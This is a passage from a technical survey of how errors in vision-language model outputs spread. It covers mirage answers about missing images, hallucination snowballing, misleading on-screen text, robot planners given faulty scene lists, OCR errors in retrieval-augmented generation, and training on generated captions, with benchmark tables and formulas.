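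The models produced mirages for 45.0 to 88.2% of the invalid images before training and for 2.9 to 18.1% afterwards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image supplied with the question | Response measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
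| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training almost eliminated mirages for black images but helped much less when the model received the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. People also find that mistake harder to notice. A software agent that acts on an outdated screenshot has the same problem, because the screenshot shows the right program but not its current state.

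One run with another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 2.9%, but the model then needlessly refused to answer 44.3% of questions about correct images. The true mirage rates are probably lower than reported, both before and after training, because the judge overcounts mirages.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training allows mirages for two reasons. One is that a model loses little by ignoring images when the questions are predictable. If $Q$ is the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, then the lowest average training loss without the image exceeds the lowest loss with it by

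$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ measures how much the image reduces that uncertainty once the question is known. For "What colour is the banana?", the image usually adds little information, so a model that always answers "yellow" has nearly the same loss as one that uses the image.

The other reason is that the training data contain no absent or mismatched images, so models aren't penalised for answering confidently about them. In an experiment that supports this, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on correct images alone raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Part of that rise may come from learning to give short, direct answers, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images didn't help either, leaving the rate at 77.3%, so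 the training had to include examples of invalid images.

### False descriptions earlier in the conversation

A VLM's earlier replies become part of its input, so a mistake in one reply can affect the next. Research in 2023 found that text-only models tend to stick to an early mistake and make further ones they would otherwise avoid. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the same thing happens when the model can still check the image.

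The 4,973 test conversations start from existing questions about photographs, such as "What color are the trousers that this boy is wearing?", to which the correct answer is "blue". ChatGPT first wrote a false answer, such as "red". The researchers changed their notes on the photograph to match, and ChatGPT turned the notes into a detailed description. In the finished conversation, the user asks for a description, the false one appears as the model's own reply, and the user then asks about the trousers. The error has to be about the colour of the trousers, because "blue" would still fit a description that was wrong only about something else, such as the colour of a bicycle.

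LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.2% of these questions correctly from the photograph alone and 15.0% after a false description. For 78% of the questions it had answered correctly from the photograph alone, it switched to the planted answer, for example from "blue" to "red".

Two further conditions help to explain the drop. In one, the earlier description was true and contained the answer. In the other, the earlier exchange was unrelated to the picture's details.

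| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 71.2% | 89.3% | 65.4% | 15.0% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.1% | 75.4% | 56.5% | 21.4% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 59.9% | 86.1% | 54.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | not reported | not reported | 52.0% |

The irrelevant exchange did little harm, so a longer conversation can't explain the drop. The true description helped every open model, which suggests that these models rely heavily on text whether or not it is correct.

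That reliance pays off if the text is accurate enough. Let $q$ be the probability that a description from another source is right about the detail in question. LLaVA-1.5's expected accuracy with the description is

$$89.3q+15.0(1-q)$$

which exceeds the 71.2% it achieves alone only if $q$ is above about 0.76. For CogVLM the threshold is about 0.80. A description less reliable than that would do more harm than good on these questions. The calculation doesn't apply to a model's own descriptions, because those can hardly add anything that the model couldn't get from the image.

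GPT-4V's accuracy fell by only 8.5 points, compared with 31 to 73 for the open models, and it sometimes corrected the false description in its answer. It refused about 12% of the questions when they were asked on their own, which lowered its starting accuracy and may make its loss look smaller. These models are old, so their losses are weak evidence of how far a current model would follow a false description.

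Telling LLaVA-1.5 to answer "based on the given image" reduced its accuracy slightly further, to 13.4%. Zhong and colleagues had more success with a method that predicts each word twice, once with the conversation history $h$ and once without it. With $v$ for the image and $x$ for the current question, it blends the two sets of scores for the next word $y$:

$$\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid v,x)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid v,h,x)$$

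A larger $\alpha$, which gives the history less weight, raised accuracy to 32.8%, still less than half the model's accuracy with the image alone. When a question doesn't depend on anything said earlier, asking it in a new conversation is a simpler remedy.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the danger with a visually impaired person who wants to cross a street. Given only the image, the model correctly advises against crossing. After it has described the scene falsely, it tells the person to cross. Unlike a sighted user, this person may have no other source of information about the traffic.

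### Contradictory text on the screen

False text can also appear inside the image. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested video models with multiple-choice questions under three conditions: no added text, text that matched the scene, and text that contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the misleading text, and the researchers put it on every frame. In one clip, a person opens a refrigerator twice, but the added text gives the count as three.

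On clips from VideoMME, a general video test, the contradictory text lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 74.1% to 58.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 42.7% to 7.1%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the text probably led Qwen3-VL-8B to choose a particular wrong answer.

These numbers come from the paper's appendix. In its main results, accuracy with contradictory text is 60.1% for Gemini and 28.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini therefore loses 14 or 15 points whichever figures are used, but Qwen3-VL-8B's loss could be anywhere from 14 to 36 points.

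Size alone doesn't solve the problem. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 41.8 points in the appendix's comparison. On another set of clips, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step barely raised its accuracy with contradictory text, from 27.8% to 29.5%. The researchers' own system raised it to 77.1% by processing the on-screen text and the scene separately and giving the language model the difference between them. But its training clips came from the same collection as the test clips, and it reached only 42.6% on VideoMME.

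The researchers also graded each contradiction from 1 (a loosely related remark) to 5 (the exact opposite of the truth). Gemini did better as the contradictions became more extreme, while the open models generally did worse. A slightly wrong caption may therefore be more likely to mislead a strong model than one that states the opposite of the truth.

A name under a speaker or a score in a football match often gives a viewer information that the pictures don't, so a model that follows on-screen text isn't always making a mistake. It makes one when it follows the text to answer a question about something the video plainly shows.

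### Robots that act on scene descriptions

Some robots plan from a written list of the objects around them and their states. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models such lists for simulated homes and asked them to turn household tasks into goals for a robot. The researchers then removed some of the objects a task needed, or replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene. For four of the models in the VirtualHome simulator, the table shows the share of objects in their goals that were not on the list.

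| Planning model | Original list | Some needed objects removed | List from an unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (14B) | 3.6% | 36.6% | 50.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 1.6% | 21.1% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 1.5% | 22.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

When a task needed an object that wasn't on the list, the correct response was to make no plan. The models often invented the missing object instead. Plans without invented objects didn't always make sense either. For example, when a task needed a washing machine and the list had none, models sometimes turned on the shower.

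This experiment treats the list as the truth, which affects how its results apply to omissions. If a VLM omits a washing machine that is in the room, a planner that "invents" one may do the right thing by accident, while a planner that follows the list will refuse a task it could have done. In a small additional test, models given an image as well as the text invented fewer objects, presumably because they could check one against the other.

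*SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied task success using faults that a language model had made unprompted. The model wrote 100 scenes and 300 instructions, and many of the scenes lacked properties that the tasks required. For example, a scene might list a cupboard without marking it as something that opens. Conventional planning software will not open such a cupboard, so it finds no plan for putting a cup inside.

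Success rates on these faulty scenes ranged from 6.3% for a method that writes a planning program in one attempt to 70.7% for the researchers' own system, SCOPE. When planning fails, SCOPE identifies the missing property, adds it to the scene and tries again. The best rival, DELTA, succeeded on 46.3% of the tasks. It also divides a task into steps and passes them to planning software, but it doesn't repair the scene. The 24-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much the missing properties lower success rates, because the systems differ in other ways and the researchers didn't run the same planners on correct versions of these scenes.

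SCOPE repairs the description to fit the plan, without checking it against a real room. That is reasonable for producing training data about imaginary homes. But if a robot in a real kitchen marked a cupboard as openable because its plan involved opening it, the robot might pull at a locked door.

An error in the very information a decision depends on can be too small to change the outcome. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, gave a simulated robot arm the position of a block from half a second earlier, when the block was still settling onto the table. The position was 2.5 cm off, but this was within the gripper's tolerance. The test was small and used one planning model, and the error was in a coordinate, not in generated text.

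Joy also corrupted the format of the language model's plans. The software rejected the plans and the robot did nothing, so every task visibly failed. A description that included a false object but was correctly formatted would pass such a format check.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planted errors concern exactly what the next question asks about, whereas most natural errors don't. The 56-point loss in accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 therefore shows the effect of an error about the detail in question. If 4% of natural descriptions contained such an error, the same loss on those would lower overall accuracy by only about 2 points. Even this estimate may be too high, because natural errors are more common on pictures that the model would often get wrong anyway.

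Zhong and colleagues also ran a small pilot with errors that the models made themselves. They had GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe images, and whenever a description contained a hallucination, they asked a question about it. For questions that the models could answer correctly without the description, more than 59% of answers repeated the hallucination when the description came first. With planted errors, the corresponding rates were 23% for GPT-4V, 78% for LLaVA-1.5 and 87% for mPLUG-Owl2.

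The wording of planted errors could bias results in either direction. ChatGPT made the whole false description agree with the planted answer, while a natural error may clash with the sentences around it and be easier to reject, so the experiments could overstate how misleading natural errors are. They could also understate it. Wang and colleagues found that detectors catch planted errors far more often than a strong model's real ones, and if a model can recognise a planted error as suspicious, it may be less likely to follow it.

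Some faults in the robot studies are more realistic than others. A VLM is unlikely to list objects from an entirely different room, but missing objects and properties are common omissions. The missing-image tests come closest to ordinary use, because a model receives the same input whether a researcher deleted the photograph or the upload failed.

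## Tests of document transcription in search and question answering

A careful person can copy out a printed page almost completely, whereas no caption states everything in a photograph. With a perfect transcript for comparison, experimenters can measure the effects of real transcription errors and don't need to plant any. They have a system answer the same questions twice, once from the perfect transcript and once from a transcript that software produced. Because the questions and the rest of the system stay the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the transcript.

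Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into text that a computer can search. Older OCR systems, such as Tesseract, find the lines of text on a page and recognise the characters mainly by their shapes. A VLM writes a transcript the way it writes a caption, so each word depends on the words before it as well as on the page.

### Garbled words and fluent wrong words

An older system that misreads "problem" tends to produce something like "prob1em", which a reader can see is wrong. A VLM is more likely to write a real word that isn't on the page. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 systems on pages with some words altered, for example by shuffling the inner letters of "problem" to make "prbolem", a misspelling that a faithful transcript would keep.

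The two older systems never changed a shuffled English word back into the original. Such corrections made up 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on shuffled words and 59% of those by olmOCR, a VLM trained for transcription. These figures are shares of the errors, which were rare, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of all the altered words. OlmOCR got about 4.8% of the altered words wrong, so it silently corrected fewer than 3% of them. Gemini-3-Flash corrected none, so VLMs can evidently avoid making such corrections.

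The altered words also caused errors elsewhere on the page, raising Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words from 0.4% to 2.9%. When the researchers asked the same model to read one highlighted word, most of its completely wrong answers were other words from the same page. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The transcriptions from all five VLMs differed more from the altered text than those from the older systems did.

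VLMs can also leave text out, especially on long pages or pages with complex layouts, according to the survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Omissions happen on clean pages too. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a model transcribing a company's environmental, social and governance scores omitted the label "Social" and its 25% weight but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores.

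### Character error rate and what it hides

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER), the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the transcript into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text:

$$\text{CER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted characters, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number added and $N$ the number in the correct text. The word error rate applies the same formula to words. A transcript with many added characters can have a CER above 100%. *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) cites an older review of newspaper digitisation that rated a CER of 1–2% as good.

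In a transcript from *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of OCR on financial documents, the figure 21,429,000 appears as 21,829,000. On a page of 2,000 characters, this error adds 0.05 percentage points to the character error rate (CER), the same as a wrong letter in "the". *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a lost minus sign or an amount moved from the debit column to the credit column.

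Whole invented passages can also have little effect on the CER. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 17 OCR systems on 175 pages from an archive of the Uruguayan military dictatorship. The archive is mostly typewritten reports, and the pages are poor scans from microfilm. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
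| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General VLM | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Surya | VLM trained for OCR | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| docTR | Older type | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract | Older type | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Qwen 3.6 was the most accurate on a typical page, but its mean character error rate (CER) is more than six times its median, so it must have failed badly on some pages. If nine pages in ten had a CER of 1.7%, the remaining tenth would have to average about 96% to produce that mean.

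Gardella and colleagues describe four kinds of failure and give examples of each, but they don't count how often each kind occurs.

- **Incomplete transcription.** The model skips part of the page, or gets stuck repeating itself after a row of dots.
- **Corrected spelling.** The page has the misspelling "avejas" and the transcript has "abejas" (bees).
- **Additions.** The model writes words for a patch with nothing readable in it, or adds names to a list.
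- **Substitutions.** The model replaces a person's name or a country with another, usually where the page is perfectly legible.

Only incomplete transcription reliably raises the character error rate (CER). On a page of 2,000 characters, a CER of 1.7% means 34 wrong characters. These could be 34 misread letters scattered over the page, or two or three invented names in a list. Researchers use this archive to investigate human rights abuses, and an invented name could lead them to investigate someone who was never on the list.

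The models invented words even though the prompt included instructions not to do so and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. Different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch, so comparing transcripts from several models might expose some of these additions.

Gardella and colleagues say they didn't measure how the errors affect later tasks such as search. The older systems might do worse there, even though their mistakes are easier to notice. DocTR got about a quarter of the words wrong on a typical page, and a search for a name will miss places where the transcript garbles that name.

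### One wrong figure in a search system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Suppose a table in a scanned report shows a company's 2023 revenue as 21,429,000, and someone asks what the revenue was.

1. OCR software transcribes the report and misreads the 4 as an 8.
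2. A program splits the transcript into passages of a few hundred words. The revenue row ends up in one of them.
3. A neural network turns each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and the system stores the vectors in an index. One wrong digit hardly changes the vector.
4. The system turns the question into a vector too and retrieves the passages with the most similar vectors. The right passage comes up because it is about revenue in 2023.
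5. The language model reads the passage and answers 21,829,000.

Retrieval worked, but the wrong answer looks just like a correct one. If the OCR software instead drops the revenue row, the system may retrieve the table and find no answer in it. If the software garbles the table's title, the system may not retrieve the table at all. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists further errors, including values that shift down a row, so that every number is correct but the revenue row contains the figure from the row above. The single wrong digit also causes a retrieval problem if the user searches for "21,429,000" itself.

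### OHRBench

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., December 2024) introduced OHRBench, the first systematic test of how OCR errors affect RAG. It has 8,561 pages from textbooks, contracts, newspapers and other documents, and 8,498 questions that GPT-4o wrote from expert-corrected transcripts.

The next table comes from a later version of the paper. Edit distance measures how much a transcript differs from the perfect one. The retrieval score measures how much of the evidence appears in the two passages the system retrieves, and the other scores measure how closely the answer's wording matches the correct answer.

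| Transcript | Edit distance | Retrieval | Answering, given the right page | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| InternVL2.5 (78B) | 0.28 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Answers based on perfect text scored only 36.1, partly because the models that wrote them were small. With text from the best OCR system, the score was 5 points, or 14%, lower. Edit distance was a poor guide to how well retrieval worked. Marker's transcripts were further from the perfect text than MinerU's, but retrieval worked better with Marker's.

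Scores fell the most on questions about charts. The whole-system score on these questions fell from 32.9 with perfect text to 19.0 with Qwen2.5-VL and 9.3 with MinerU, which can't transcribe charts. On questions about plain text, the score fell only 4.4 points with Qwen2.5-VL.

Zhang and colleagues also varied two kinds of noise. Semantic noise changes what the text says, such as when a word is misread. They produced it by adding blemishes to the page images until an annotator couldn't tell the blemishes from real damage, and then running OCR on the images. Formatting noise changes how the transcript represents the text without changing its meaning, for example with stray commands for bold type.

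Severe semantic noise cut most retrieval and answering scores by nearly half. Formatting noise had little effect on scores for questions about plain text, but for questions about tables, formulas and charts it lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7% and answering scores by up to 9.1%. A larger answering model handled both kinds of noise better, especially formatting noise. That makes sense, because a capable model can ignore a stray formatting command but can't tell from the number 21,829,000 alone that the 8 should be a 4.

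### Losses in retrieval and losses in answering

In May 2026, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues released a harder test, InduOCRBench, in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*. It has 570 business and other documents, most of them of 11 difficult types, such as very long pages and tables that run across several pages. Annotators transcribed the documents by correcting OCR output, and recorded bold type, colours and underlining as well as the words.

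The RAG system split each transcript into passages of up to 256 tokens, retrieved ten of them and had GPT-5 answer the question. Another model judged whether the answer was right (accuracy) and whether the retrieved passages contained the evidence for it (recall). With perfect transcripts, accuracy averaged 89.8%. With transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL, the best of the ten OCR systems tested, it was 73.5%. (Another part of the paper puts accuracy with perfect text at 100% for every document type, so those figures are probably rescaled.)

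The average loss of 16 points hides large differences between document types:

| Document type | Change in recall | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Very long pages | −21.8 points | −20.2 points |
| Very wide pages | −21.7 | −21.9 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Visually styled pages | −10.6 | −41.2 |

OCR loses or scrambles much of the text on very long pages, such as shopping receipts and phone screenshots, so the system often can't find the evidence. The fall in recall is large enough to explain the whole fall in accuracy.

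On visually styled pages, where colour, underlining or strikethrough carries meaning, the system still usually finds the right passage. Even if every retrieval failure prevented a correct answer, that would explain only about a quarter of the 41-point loss. The rest must arise when GPT-5 answers from a passage that has the right words but has lost their styling.

In one contract in the study, someone had struck through the delivery deadline of "ninety (90)" days and replaced it with "sixty (60)", and had changed the penalty from $5,000 to $2,000 a day in the same way. The OCR software transcribed every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The answering model failed to identify which terms applied and attributed the conflicting terms to drafting errors in the contract.

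As with planted errors, the 41-point drop comes from questions that depend on exactly what the transcript has lost, so it is not typical of questions about styled documents. GPT-5 wrote most of the benchmark's questions, but people wrote the ones for styled pages and asked specifically about the styling, such as what was underlined or marked in red. Someone who asks for the supplier's name would get the right answer whether or not the transcript kept the strikethrough.

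The opposite happened on pages with watermarks. The OCR systems made many errors there, but the answers were still mostly right, presumably because the surrounding text made up for scattered misreadings.

### Giving the answering model the page

An image of the contract shows the strikethrough, so giving GPT-5 the image should help. Sun and colleagues tested this by retrieving passages from the transcript as before, then sending GPT-5 images of the source pages instead of the text.

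| Transcript used for retrieval | GPT-5 answers from text | GPT-5 answers from page images |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 89.8% | 54.0% |
| OCR | 73.5% | 52.9% |

Adding images to the OCR transcripts lowered accuracy by another 20 points instead of making up for the OCR errors. The accuracy gap between perfect and OCR transcripts shrank from 16 points to 1, mainly because accuracy with the perfect transcripts fell even more. Images raised accuracy only on styled pages, from 40.3% to 51.6%, where a gap of 7.8 points between perfect and OCR transcripts remained.

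Newer models tested on other documents showed the reverse, scoring higher with page images than with OCR text. Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, gave four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pages that contained the answer. On a company's support articles, the models averaged 70.8% from page images and 61.1% from OCR text. On a public set of long documents, the averages were 65.9% and 56.4%.

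The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. Nearly all the questions about the support articles needed something visual, such as a screenshot. Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found but Not Read*, gave a small open model page images with and without a transcript. The transcript raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions about text and lowered it by 4.6 points on questions about charts and figures. But the label "visual" can be misleading, since about 74% of the questions classified as visual in *PILAR* (2026) had their answer in the OCR text.

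Xia and colleagues also found that images alone did so badly because the model could read the evidence but couldn't find it among the 16 dense pages it received at once. On questions with a single piece of evidence, it answered 35.0% correctly from images alone, 50.6% with OCR text added and 69.1% with the exact text added. Replacing the added OCR text with cropped images of the same passages kept about nine-tenths of its benefit, while drawing red boxes around the passages on the full pages gave none.

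Transcripts and images also fail on different questions. In Pottanigari and colleagues' tests, models answered 19 to 25% of the questions correctly with only one of the two. Supplying both raised the GPT models' accuracy on the support articles by about 5 points over images alone, but did not help the Gemini models.

### Searching by image instead of transcript

Image-based document retrieval avoids transcription when it looks for a page. A VLM turns each patch of the page image into a vector, and the system compares these vectors with the question's. Most, Winjum and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in OCR Translation?*, write a page's score, in simplified form, as

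$$s=\max_j\frac{q^\top e_j}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

where $q$ is the question's vector and $e_j$ the vector of patch $j$. The fraction is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, so the score depends on the best-matching patch. Text retrieval in their study used the same fraction, with one vector for the whole transcript.

One study compared retrieval from transcripts with retrieval from page images on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, many of them old scans. Retrieval from transcripts by Llama 3.2, a large VLM, put the right document among the top five for 63.6% of the questions. Image-based retrieval with ColQwen2 did so for 35.5%. On almost illegible scans, the results were 59.3% and 31.1%.

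The result was reversed on a public benchmark that ColQwen2 had been trained for, where it scored 66.7% against 40.6% for the transcripts. (The paper gives the same scores for two different OCR systems on this benchmark, which may be a mistake.) So image-based retrieval did well only on familiar material. The comparison on the Energy Department documents may also favour transcripts, because a text-only model wrote the questions, presumably from a transcript.

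Transcript quality can determine the outcome of such comparisons. In *Retrieval or Representation?*, Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) kept BM25, an old word-matching search method, and changed only how they prepared the text. Better OCR and language-specific processing raised its success rate by up to 8.9 points on average across 15 languages. A text search can't find a figure that the transcript leaves out, so even a rough description helps a lot. On pages full of figures, adding a small VLM's descriptions to the transcripts raised the success rate by up to 31.1 points.

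Most and colleagues had no perfect transcripts, so they can't show how many of the failed searches were due to OCR errors. They also can't show whether images lead to better answers, because the language model answered from OCR text even in the image-based system.

### What a perfect transcript leaves out

OHRBench and InduOCRBench give strong evidence that transcription errors cause wrong answers. Because they score retrieval and answering separately, they also show roughly which stage the errors affect. They don't separate the loss caused by false text from the loss caused by missing text, since a real transcript usually contains both. Omissions probably account for a good part of the loss, since they include the charts that MinerU skipped and the strikethrough missing from the contract's transcript.

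The result also depends on what counts as a perfect transcription. If Sun and colleagues' annotators had copied only the words, the strikethrough would have been missing from both versions of the contract, and the comparison would have shown no loss.

Accuracy counts giving a wrong figure and finding no figure as the same mistake, whereas CaptionQA's "cannot answer" option distinguishes them. Someone who gets no figure for the company's revenue will probably open the report and look, while someone who gets 21,829,000 may just use it. Neither benchmark involved people who could check an answer against the original page, so the losses are in the accuracy of the system's answers. The number of bad decisions that follow could be much smaller.

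## Experiments on models trained with generated captions

A wrong figure in a transcript affects answers about that figure, but errors in generated captions used to train a new model can affect whatever that model later draws or writes. Developers sometimes train a model on hundreds of millions of such captions. Most experiments on these effects concern text-to-image generators, which draw a picture from a written description called the prompt. A few concern VLMs and image encoders.

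### Why developers replace web text

Pictures on the web often come with alt-text, short text that stands in for a picture when a user can't see it. Early open image generators were trained on pictures paired with their alt-text. As Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, under web guidelines alt-text should convey what an image means, which needn't be a literal description. The alt-text of a portrait may name the sitter and the photographer but leave out the clothes and the background. Some alt-text is also wrong, such as the text for one photograph of a motorcycle, which went on to advertise bedroom furniture.

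Recaptioning means replacing this text with captions from a VLM. Segalis and colleagues trained a Google captioning model on a small set of human-written examples and used it to write short and long captions for 10 million pictures. Raters then scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully and completely the texts described 100 pictures. The alt-text averaged 2.9, the short captions 3.6 and the long ones 4.3. The new captions still had faults. The short caption for the motorcycle left out the furniture and gave the make as Benelli, although the alt-text identified it as a Ducati.

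The researchers further trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures with the new captions, and trained a second copy on the same pictures with their alt-text. Raters judged whether the generated pictures fully followed the prompts.

| Generator | Ordinary prompts (MSCOCO) | Difficult prompts (DrawBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| Further training on alt-text | 33.4% | 13.2% |
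| Further training on generated captions | 48.1% | 22.1% |

Both copies were trained on the same pictures, so the captions must explain most of the gain. The captioning model makes mistakes, but its text could still improve the generator this much because the alternative, alt-text, was worse. The experiment can't show how much better the generator would have been with correct captions.

The same limit applies to newer comparisons with web text. *OpenVision 2* (2025) reports significant improvements in an image encoder after its developers replaced alt-text with generated captions. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) found that generated captions contained about 20 times as many of the concepts in its tests as web captions did, which may explain the improvements. Such a large advantage in recall could make up for many false statements.

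Recaptioning is now routine. *Lens* (2026), from Microsoft, used GPT-4.1 to write captions averaging 109 words for 800 million pictures. At this scale, a captioning model's speed matters as well as its accuracy. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a collection of 100 million captioned pictures, tested captioning models against 1,520 captions that people had corrected. It preferred a small version of Qwen3-VL to a larger one because the small one wrote around 50 short or medium captions a second. The small version scored 1.68 for overall quality and the larger one scored 1.73.

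Generated captions can also lose information from the web text. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), generated video captions improved search compared with user-written captions but lowered classification accuracy. The paper suggests repetitive phrasing as a possible cause, although its analysis found only about 3% repetition. Users may also mention things a captioning model can't identify from the pictures, as the alt-text did with the Ducati. Giving the captioning model the alt-text along with the picture, which *OpenVision 2* also tried, might preserve some of those details.

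### Wrong labels and missing labels

Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, write the quantity that training minimises as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\rVert^2\right]$$

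Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction of that noise, $z_t$ the noisy picture, $t$ the amount of noise and $\tau(c)$ the caption $c$ in vector form. The formula has no term for the caption's accuracy, so the model learns to draw whatever pictures tend to accompany that caption.

A false caption therefore acts as a wrong label. If a share $e$ of the captions that mention a red mug belong to pictures of other mugs, the training pictures $x$ for that caption are a mixture:

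$$p_{\text{train}}(x\mid c)=(1-e)\,p_{\text{true}}(x\mid c)+e\,p_{\text{false}}(x\mid c)$$

With $e=0.1$, a model that learned this mixture perfectly would draw the wrong colour one time in ten. In practice, generators use settings that strengthen the prompt's influence, which probably lowers that error rate.

An omission leaves part of the picture unlabelled. If a picture shows a mug, a pan and a lit hob, but the caption leaves out the hob, an image generator trained on the pair learns nothing from it about the words "lit hob". The generator may also learn that hobs come with mugs and pans, and draw a hob when the prompt mentions only a mug and a pan.

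A VLM trained on captions is trained to reproduce them. False statements in the captions therefore train it to write things the picture doesn't show, and omissions train it to leave things out.

### Varying precision and recall

Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of error with 8,012 pictures that had detailed human-written captions. Each picture had a main caption and others for particular regions. To vary recall, they added captions for zero to three regions. To vary precision, they replaced some sentences with false versions that a language model wrote by changing details or rearranging words.

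They then trained the generator PixArt-α on each combination and scored it with T2I-CompBench, a five-part test. A VLM checked the colours, shapes and textures in the generated pictures, object-detection software checked positions, and CLIP checked interactions between objects. The table shows the average scores.

| True sentences | No region captions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.270 | 0.281 | 0.300 |
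| 25% | 0.257 | 0.283 | 0.293 | 0.314 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.324 |
| 75% | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.328 | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.338 | 0.341 | 0.347 |

Both properties helped at every level. Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more, partly because entirely true captions without region details scored higher (0.320) than entirely false ones with three regions (0.300), even though the false captions had nearly three times as many nouns. False sentences lowered the colour score most. Without region captions, it was 0.184 when all sentences were false and 0.344 when all were true.

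That conclusion depends on comparing extremes. No developer would train on captions in which every sentence is wrong. In HalDec-Bench, between 73% and 94% of the captioning models' sentences were correct, so the bottom two rows of the table are the most relevant. For captions with 75% true sentences and no region details, correcting all the false sentences raised the score by 0.021, while adding three regions raised it by 0.037. Captions with three regions but only half their sentences true (0.324) did slightly better than short captions without errors. At realistic error rates, these results are a good reason for developers to want more detail, provided the extra sentences are about as accurate as the rest.

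The false sentences were also mild in that most of each one was usually still true, so a caption in the 0% row could have a caption precision well above zero. But some had rearranged words, which may have harmed training in ways that a fluent false statement wouldn't.

The researchers repeated the test with captions that three VLMs wrote for 118,000 MSCOCO pictures. They used the captions to train two versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and XL.

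| Captioning model | Things mentioned per caption | Statements judged true | Score, version 2.1 | Score, version XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.9 | 91.1% | 0.384 | 0.365 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.1 | 93.1% | 0.377 | 0.338 |
| uform | 6.5 | 83.1% | 0.371 | 0.328 |

Generators trained on BLIP-2's captions did better than those trained on uform's, although BLIP-2's captions mentioned only a third as many things. This supports favoring precision over the amount of content. But generators trained on LLaVA's captions did better still, and those captions had slightly lower precision than BLIP-2's and more than twice the content. LLaVA's measured precision of 91.1% may also be too high, because a LLaVA model judged which statements were true.

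### When the less accurate captions did better

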